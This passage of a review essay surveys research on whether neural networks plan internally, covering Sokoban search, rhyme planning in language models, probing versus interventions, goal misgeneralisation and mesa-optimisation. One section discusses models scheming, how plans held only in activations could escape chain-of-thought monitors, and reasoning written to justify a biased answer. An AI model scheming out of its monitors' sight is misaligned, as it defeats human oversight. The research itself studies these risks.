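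Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other networks they trained from different random weights, and they found the pattern of inhibition in most of the four. In the main network, that pattern was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps. The solution therefore arises in more than one training run, although all five networks have the same architecture and learned the same game.

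### Whether the network searches

In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They defined search as generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest value. They had seen the DRC's plan for a box change from one route to another, but had no evidence that it represented two routes at once.

The researchers also failed to find a value for each plan. A probe that used the whole board could predict the value head's estimate almost perfectly, but they think it was just counting the squares the player would still step on. Probes on single squares did worse, and their outputs didn't correspond to separate plans. The number of thinking steps a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions the search algorithm A* had to examine to solve it.

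Bush and colleagues had instead described the algorithm as a parallel search from both ends, in which the network evaluates routes and revises them. Their evidence for this description was a set of examples. In one, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, two boxes exchanged targets, and in a third, several paths grew at the same time. The network also adapted its plan in levels where walls appeared or disappeared. These examples are convincing evidence of revision and parallel growth, but they don't establish that the network evaluates routes, because a heuristic can correct a plan without the network comparing it with another.

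The mechanism in the later paper shows that Bush and colleagues were largely right. Paths grow from both ends and in parallel, two routes for the same box can exist at once, and the network strengthens one while weakening the other. Taufeeque and colleagues now say that the process implements bidirectional search. The mechanism also makes the earlier mismatch with A* much less important, since the mismatch is evidence against a search that resembles A* but not against search in general. A* examines positions one after another, so it takes longer when there are more of them. The DRC extends many paths simultaneously, so its thinking time should depend more on how far they have to grow.

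The absence of a value estimate is harder to explain away. The strength of a path's activation doesn't measure how much reward the path will earn, though Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it acts as a kind of value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network takes the direction with the strongest activation. Each step lowers the score, so a good measure of reward would be higher for shorter paths. To test this, the researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, and wrote most of both into the network's activations so that each was two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

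The network selects whichever path connects first and most strongly. This is normally the shorter one, because a path grows by about a square per convolution, so the network can find short routes without calculating their length. Many people would still call this search, since breadth-first search also finds the shortest route by taking the first one to reach the goal. The network generates alternatives, checks them against the walls and keeps one that works. Whether it meets the definition depends on whether "highest value" can mean the strongest activation or has to mean an estimate of the outcome.

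The evidence supports search over routes for individual boxes, but not over complete solutions to a level. The hardest part of Sokoban is often choosing the order in which to move the boxes, because one box can block another. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. They also report that slightly moving an obstacle or the player can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In a level from their first study, the player tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. A planner that compared complete solutions should reject that plan, since it leaves another target empty.

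The later paper goes on to call the network a mesa-optimiser, which also depends on whether it represents an objective.

### AI agents on the same question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems repeat this research. Their system, Station, runs six agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which choose their own experiments and read one another's results. The agents received a trained network, the box-pushing game and the question of whether such networks form internal plans. They had no access to the web or to the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote.

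Du and Chung divided that paper's findings into 11 claims. Over three runs, the agents' reports recovered an average of 8.33 of these claims, or 75.8%. Two other agent systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The agents were best at finding representations of future moves with probes, and worse at working out how the plan develops or using the representations to change it. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

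A GPT-5.5 agent graded the reports, and its verdicts matched those of an author of the original paper on 64 of 66 sampled judgements. A more serious concern is that the models may have seen the paper's findings in training, since it appeared in 2025. However, the other systems used the same models and did poorly, which suggests that recall alone was not enough.

The result is encouraging for automating tests for planning, but it doesn't help decide whether the DRC searches, because the agents earned credit for agreeing with Bush and colleagues, including on the disputed claim that the network evaluates its plans.

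## Testing for planning in language models

Some language models plan ahead in their activations, but the evidence so far concerns plans of only a few words. In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, seems to choose a rhyming word before it begins the line that ends with it. In similar tests of models with public weights, most of the models seemed to use the previous line to find the rhyme instead of choosing a word in advance.

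### What is different about text

A language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes. Its attention heads can read the activations of every earlier token, so a plan computed at one token could guide the model many tokens later. Researchers therefore have to find both the token and the layer at which a plan forms.

A model can also write its plan down and read it back. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning *explicit* if the plan is part of the output, as in a chain of thought, and *implicit* if the plan exists only in the activations. Anyone can read an explicit plan, so tests on activations are mainly for implicit plans.

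Each chess puzzle had a single best line to look for, but a sentence usually has many good continuations. Rhyming couplets are a useful exception because we know roughly where the rhyming word will come and how it will sound, and the words just before it don't determine which word it will be.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for implicit planning. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word, and this representation causes it to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would still have written "is" next without the representation, so there is no backward planning.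 *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* is stricter and requires the representation to influence all the tokens that lead up to the planned one.

Backward planning is the closer parallel to Leela's look-ahead, in which the rook's later move affects the choice of the knight's move.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

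To find out, they used a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary model trained to reproduce part of the network's computation with features that are easier to interpret. Theirs had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for the first line's rhyme sound were active on its last token. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

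The transcoder only approximates the network, so the researchers checked the result by changing these features in Claude itself:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the final word changed only if they did this at the newline. The same change at any other token had no effect.
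- The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", through features that promote comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

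These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The suppression experiments are the best evidence that Claude plans by itself, because they remove something the model had computed. The 70% figure shows that Claude can write towards a word someone supplied, even one that doesn't rhyme. The model also represented two candidate words at once, but nobody has shown that it compared their values, so this isn't yet evidence of search.

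It's also unclear how often Claude plans in this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Maar and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment because the model is private.

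### Planning a word or two ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs some information about the noun before it writes "a" or "an". Of the 458 such descriptions, 105 required "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between did so less often.

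Inability to find the answer doesn't fully explain the small models' failure. In a similar task about how many animals remain after some have left, they produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They had the right number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. Changing random features didn't produce this improvement. The "accountant" feature works largely through other features, including some that promote the article. When the researchers froze all the others, so that it could only promote "an" directly as a word that often comes before "accountant", the effect was much weaker.

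This is good evidence of planning, but the plan is very short. Tests for longer plans, using rhyming couplets, were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly in about 60% of 985 couplets, usually without planning the rhyme in advance. About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and caused attention heads to copy the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers activated these features early, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

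To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the remaining words led to the new rhyme more easily than the original line did. They did not, so the models had switched rhymes without adapting the earlier words to lead to the new one.

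A small minority of couplets were exceptions. In some, a feature for "night" became active shortly before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models were more likely to adapt the preceding words to fit.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, first in tasks that are common and matter most for the training loss. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it receives "an" as its next input anyway, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own output, which the researchers think may create more pressure to plan.

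### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method, which they applied to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines from one rhyme family, A, and did the same for another family, B. The difference gives a *steering vector*:

**s** = 1.5 × (mean activations for B − mean activations for A)

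They then added **s** to the activations of a single token at the end of a new line from family A. Gemma2 9B, for example, normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without it.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the models had written without steering, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model for a new final word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

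The regeneration test is less demanding than the one Hanna and Ameisen used. If a first line about a bird's wing leads to a second line about birds, "sing" is a likely ending even if the model never planned it. The steering result also depends on which token's activations the researchers changed. They chose the token that worked best, which in most models was the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may only change the word that the model has to rhyme with, and the rhyme could still have no effect on the second line until near its end.

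The newline is a more informative place to intervene because nothing has to rhyme with it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also distinguished two kinds of evidence. A position has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can predict the rhyming word from it much better than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activations with those from a different couplet changes the rhyme to match.

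Probing found representations compatible with planning at the newline in the largest model of each family. The rhyming word came about eight tokens later on average, a distance at which probes on ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the Gemma-3 family, the newline's advantage over the first token of the new line rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

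Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They used five pairs and 20 completions for each, and counted how often the model adopted the other line's rhyme when they replaced a token's activations in every layer:

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
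| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The newline was an active site only in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one layer at a time showed that this model relies on the last word in its early layers and on the newline from about layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. The other models rely on the last word throughout, even where a probe can read the rhyme at the newline. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

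Even the result for Gemma is weaker than the one for Claude. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so the newline may store only the rhyme sound until the end of the line. They didn't show that Gemma had selected a particular word in advance or that such a word shaped the rest of the line. Models in which the newline didn't affect the rhyme could still form a short plan later in the line, as Qwen3 sometimes does with "in the night".

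### Two studies of small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six ways of changing a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, including steering vectors and activation patching. None produced the intended word. To check that steering worked, he tried it on factual recall. Steering with the difference between the activations for France and Germany changed the answer "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. The same procedure succeeded with a probability of less than 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups.

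Jacopin first concluded that planning must take a form that these methods can't detect, because he had succeeded with features from a transcoder. By suppressing the features for one rhyme and activating the feature for "around", he raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 45.7%. But this worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, where a feature that promotes "around" can raise its probability without changing any plan. In a corrected version in July 2026, he reported that the newline had no effect in these models. Citing the results of Maar and colleagues, he also said that his claim that transcoders are necessary applied only to the six methods he had tried.

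A simpler explanation for the comparison with factual recall is therefore that the small model had no rhyme plan to change. Success with Paris and Berlin shows that steering can redirect a fact, but not that it would detect a plan if there were one.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested this explanation by making the model write the whole line. When he activated "around" at the newline, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with that word. The lines still ended with the original rhyme. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" kept the rhyme with "about".

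The number of lines ending in the new rhyme group also rose from 21 to 38, but this is weak evidence that the intervention changed the rhymes, because the count included lines that started with "around" and repeated it at the end. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero.

He then repeated the test without a transcoder, so that a poor choice of features couldn't explain a failure. He used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's activations from one to the other in every layer. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The two newlines had different activations, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model hardly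 used it for the rhyme.

Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered", because his methods could have missed one stored elsewhere. His result fits the other evidence, in which the smallest models show the least planning, but it provides little evidence about large models. None of these studies tests a Claude model more recent than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024, or an open model with more than 70 billion parameters.

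### Why probes find more than interventions confirm

Hanna and Ameisen also found that a probe can predict a model's output from activations that have little effect on that output. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In most layers of Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 60 to 70 out of 100. Earlier researchers had treated similar results as evidence of planning. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, that animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal didn't change.

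A probe can predict a model's later text even if the model hasn't planned it, because the prompt often makes that text predictable. If a story begins beside a pond, a duck is more likely to appear than a lion. The probe can learn to predict "duck" from the model's representation of the pond, even if the model hasn't yet chosen an animal. Hanna and Ameisen describe an extreme case, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, though the task requires no planning.

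If the newline token attends to the last word of a line, its activations will contain information about the rhyme, whether or not later computation uses it. Ma and Rui suggest that this could explain some of their own probe results.

Some of the gap may also come from interventions that fail to change a real plan. In the animal experiment, the first sentence of the story was still in the prompt, so the model could have used it to choose the same animal again. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features contribute to the choice, an experimenter would have to change all of them. They still think planning is unlikely here, because the models wrote phrases such as "a small, curious fox" that would suit many other animals just as well.

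### Plans that a model doesn't write down

Implicit planning matters for safety because it may not appear in a model's written reasoning, which people can read to monitor the model. Researchers have caught models scheming by using this kind of monitoring, but only because the models wrote their plans down. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model that can plan in its activations could scheme without alerting such a monitor.

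A model's written explanation may also fail to describe how it computed an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of the model's features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model may have learned to add and to explain addition separately, so it wasn't necessarily lying.

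A more worrying case is when a model settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning to support it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often produced a chain of thought that justified it. They regard this as implicit planning, with the answer as the goal and the written reasoning as the means of reaching it. Researchers could test this by finding a representation of the answer in the model's activations before the reasoning begins, changing it and seeing whether the reasoning changes to match.

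Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they recommend watching for it as models grow. Their method works best when researchers can trace back from a particular word, such as "accountant" or the final answer to a question. A hidden goal may affect many decisions without producing such a word. They suggest tracing back from a broader action instead, such as refusing a request, but they haven't tested this.

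## Testing for an objective as well as a plan

Researchers can find a network's plan without learning what the plan is for. Suppose a probe shows that a Sokoban-playing network is about to push a box onto a target. The network may have chosen this route because it ends on a target, because it ends beside a wall, or because similar routes worked in training. Hubinger and colleagues count a network as a mesa-optimiser only if it selects plans by an objective it represents. To show that a network does this, researchers have to find the represented objective and check that changing it changes the plans.

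### What an agent does when the coin moves

Researchers first studied learned objectives through behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

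The agent's behaviour in training fits at least three goals: reach the coin, reach the wall or keep moving right. Its behaviour when the coin is moved is evidence against the first goal but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal. They were highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and did not differ significantly when a coin was visible. Anyone who inferred the agent's objective from these estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

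Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in two other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the other game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

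Tests like these can only separate the goals that somebody has thought of. The CoinRun agent may also have no represented goal, just a rule such as "go right and jump over obstacles". Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares the probability of a route τ if the agent is pursuing some goal *R* with its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary policy *d*:

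Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) > Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability of each goal or policy before anyone sees the route. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also uses only the agent's route, so a good enough set of heuristics would pass too. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

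Even success can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, although the coin was visible behind the agent.

More varied training makes the failure less common. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. Better behaviour doesn't show what objective, if any, the network represents. *High level interpretability*, a proposal for detecting objectives inside networks, argues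 that behaviour is not enough to identify them with confidence, partly because a deceptively aligned network would behave well when tested.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

One of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two.

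Three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. The choice of a planner that compared routes should depend only on the number of steps, so this behaviour looks more like a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese.

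About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the location of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from another maze changed the mouse's preferred move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that layer was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze.

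But Mini and colleagues couldn't send the mouse everywhere by editing channels, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. In small mazes, the average probability of each step on the direct route to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. They conclude that the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes certain channels as a representation of the network's goal. However, editing these channels changes where the network represents the cheese, and a mouse with a fixed goal of reaching cheese would also follow a false location. To change the objective, an edit would have to make the mouse seek something other than cheese, wherever that was. The experiments also don't show that the network plans its route.

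### A language model's map and plan

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes for what a model represents about its surroundings and its next moves. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and wall density.

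The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like the collecting of surplus keys, this behaviour could come from an objective or a habit.

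To find out whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the grid, the researchers decoded a map from its activations. Their probe, a small neural network, took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted what was in that square. It was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, but the goal's most likely position in them was on average less than two squares from its true position.

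The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them, while about 87% of its moves were optimal in the real grid. The decoded map therefore predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did.

Its mistakes are more informative, because an average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be true, but if the map misplaces the goal by a square or two, some bad moves will look right by chance. The evidence would be stronger if maps with random errors of the same size explained fewer of the mistakes.

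They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves. It had to output all ten at once, so that it couldn't use earlier predictions to work out later ones. The decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model wrote its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model may have already written down its next move by the time of the later prediction, so the 66.5% isn't clear evidence of a plan hidden in the activations.

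At best, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low baseline because a route that starts by going right often keeps going right. The decoder therefore found some information about later moves, but not a reliable plan.

The causal evidence is the weakest. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Doing this in one layer, at the tokens where their probes had decoded the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show where the model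 represents its goal. The researchers leave the causal link as an open problem.

The goal in this study also comes from the prompt, whereas a network acquires a mesa-objective in training. A probe that finds the goal square therefore shows only that the model represents the task it was given.

### An optimiser whose objective we can write down

Researchers have named the objective exactly in one kind of network. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence of numbers. Each sequence followed its own randomly chosen rule, so the networks couldn't memorise the rules and had to infer each one from the sequence. The researchers proposed that the networks do this by using gradient descent within the forward pass to fit a small model to the examples in their input.

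In the simplest case, the small model is a single weight *w* that predicts *y* as *w* times *x*. Its objective is to minimise the squared error on the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (y_i − w·x_i)²

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is the sum of (w·x − y)·x over the examples:

(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

Gradient descent subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, so the new weight is 0 + 1 = 1. The prediction for an input of 3 is now 1 × 3 = 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6, but the step has reduced the error *L* from 10 to 2.5. Another step would raise the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

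An attention layer can get the same result without storing *w*. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives 3 and 6, and then multiplies these by the corresponding earlier answers, which gives 6 and 24. It adds these to get 30 and multiplies by 0.1 to get 3. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, can carry out such a step exactly.

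Their trained single-layer networks learned almost exactly this algorithm. The pattern was visible in the weights, and the networks' errors matched those of one well-tuned step of gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) later proved that training leads a one-layer linear transformer to this solution if the first elements of the sequences meet a certain condition, and that the resulting algorithm recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition. The evidence is less direct for ordinary transformers with several layers. Their errors fall nearly as they would over a matching number of optimisation steps, and probes can predict the next element more accurately from later layers.

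We can name the objective here because the researchers designed the task, derived the algorithm from the error formula and found the same algorithm in the weights. But no part of the one-layer network computes the error *L*. The weights encode only a procedure for reducing it, so it is debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly, as the 2019 definition requires.

The learned objective can also be wrong for a new task. The networks learned to treat every pair of neighbouring elements as an example. If someone gives them the separate examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) as the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, they also learn from the false example (2, 2). Von Oswald and colleagues found that this made predictions worse.

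This objective is still very far from a goal about the world. It concerns only the numbers in the input, and the fitted model lasts only as long as the input does. The network cannot act to make the numbers easier to predict, and it has no reason to protect its objective from further training. Von Oswald and colleagues call their system a toy model of mesa-optimisation, and Taufeeque and colleagues say that such regression isn't agentic behaviour.

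### What a convincing test would need

In a game-playing network, researchers would first have to find a representation of what its plans are meant to achieve, separate from the plan itself and from the network's information about the board. They would then change that representation and check whether the network makes new plans that serve the new objective.

For example, suppose researchers edit a Sokoban network to try to make it push boxes into corners instead of onto targets. A probe should show that the network still represents the targets where they are, since otherwise the edit may only have given it a false picture of the board. The network should find routes to the corners in levels that the researchers didn't use to design the edit. It should go around walls, move boxes in a workable order and find another route if something blocks the first. Random edits of the same size shouldn't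 have this effect.

Researchers can show that an objective guides a network's planning by changing the objective and finding that the network works out the new route itself. If they instead write a route to a corner into the activations and the network follows it, they have shown only that the network follows its plan. Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search would also require the network to work out its own route after its objective is changed.

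A network that always plays the same game may store its objective in its weights rather than its activations, as the one-layer transformer does with its error formula. Researchers would then have to change the weights that give targets their special role, but the rest of the test would be the same.

### The Sokoban network by this standard

In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues called their network a model organism for learned planning, meaning a simple system studied to understand more complicated ones. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the much stronger claim that the same network shows that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They base this claim on the network's planning process and on what they regard as its learned value function.

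This value function is the strength of each path's activations, which determines the choice of route. In their presentation, Taufeeque and colleagues describe it more cautiously as "sort of a value function". The analogy is reasonable, but a value function only estimates how much each option contributes to success, which the objective defines. The difference matters because the CoinRun agent's value estimates pointed to a different goal from the one it seemed to pursue.

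The network also favours whichever path connects first, whereas the training reward penalises every step. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference benign, presumably because shorter paths usually connect first.

None of their experiments gives the network a new aim, and it is unclear exactly what its current aim is. The network could be trying to put every box on a target, which the reward is meant to encourage, or just to connect each box to some target. In the level where the player keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, its behaviour fits the second aim better, though it could also be a planning error.

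The Sokoban network therefore meets part of the standard. It has a plan that controls its moves, and it chooses between routes by a rule that researchers can describe. If we count that rule as an objective, the network is a very limited mesa-optimiser. But nobody has shown that it represents the aim of filling the targets separately from its method of drawing paths to them, or that changing this aim would redirect its plans.

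The network is still a good place to test for an objective. Eight of its channels mainly mark the targets, and Taufeeque and colleagues know which weights start a path beside each target. If they made those weights respond to corners instead, they could see whether the rest of the network planned for the new destination. They say they hope their study will encourage work on identifying a model's goal. That describes the evidence more accurately than their claim to have settled the question.

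## Judging a negative result

When a test finds no planning, the network may not plan, or the test may have missed it. How much the result should change our minds depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects planning when planning is present. None of the studies of chess, Go, Sokoban and language models has measured the sensitivity of its methods, so their negative results are hard to weigh.

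### How much a null should change our minds

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a network plans. Let *s* be the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability that the test reports planning in a network that doesn't plan. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the network plans after a null:

P(plans | null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If half of 1,000 networks plan, a test with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 will give negative results for 400 of the 500 planners and 475 of the 500 non-planners. A network that tests negative therefore still has about a 46% chance (400 out of 875) of being a planner, only slightly below the 50% chance before the test. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and the same false-positive rate, the test misses only 50 planners, and the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows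 the real ones.

The weaker test is much more informative when it finds something. It detects 100 planners and gives 25 false alarms, so a positive result raises the probability of planning from 50% to 80%. The same method can therefore give good evidence of planning in one network and almost no evidence against it in another.

Repeating a weak test helps much only if its errors are independent. Ten independent null results from a test with a sensitivity of 0.2 would lower the probability that the network plans from 50% to about 15%. But if a decoder misses plans because it is built for the wrong format, it will probably miss them every time, and the last nine null results add very little evidence.

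Trying many methods creates the opposite problem, false positives. If ten independent methods each have a false-positive rate of 5%, at least one will falsely detect planning in about 40% of networks that don't plan. A positive result therefore has to be weighed together with the earlier nulls. Eftekharizadeh (2026) warns in *What Would Falsify It?* that if researchers keep replacing methods that fail, the eventual success of one is not evidence.

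The false-positive rate can also be much higher than researchers assume. Eftekharizadeh gave language models a hint that named a wrong answer, then tested whether they used the hint again when explaining their choice. In one model, changing the activations along a direction that encoded the hint had a much larger effect than changing them along a random direction. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Without this second control, the result would have looked convincing.

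### The board decoder and Leela

The decoder study found no consistent sign of planning in a chess network. The decoder succeeded on a Game of Life network where the answers were known, but that network didn't plan and its training suited the method, so this success is little evidence that the decoder can detect plans in chess. If it had a 20% chance of detecting planning in a chess network that does plan, the negative result should hardly change our estimate of whether this one plans.

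Jenner and colleagues did find future moves in Leela, a chess transformer, but the two results are compatible. The decoder study used a convolutional network in the style of AlphaZero, and one network might look ahead even if the other doesn't.

Both networks might also look ahead. The evidence in Leela concerns particular squares, such as h4 in the knight puzzle, where the activations contain information about the rook's later move. The activations still contain the current position, so a decoder that has to draw one complete board could reproduce that position and miss the information on h4, or draw a stray piece there. Jenner and colleagues also trained their probe on the correct third moves, whereas the decoder had no correct boards to train on for the middle layers. They selected puzzles in which look-ahead seemed most likely to matter, and the decoder study reports no such selection.

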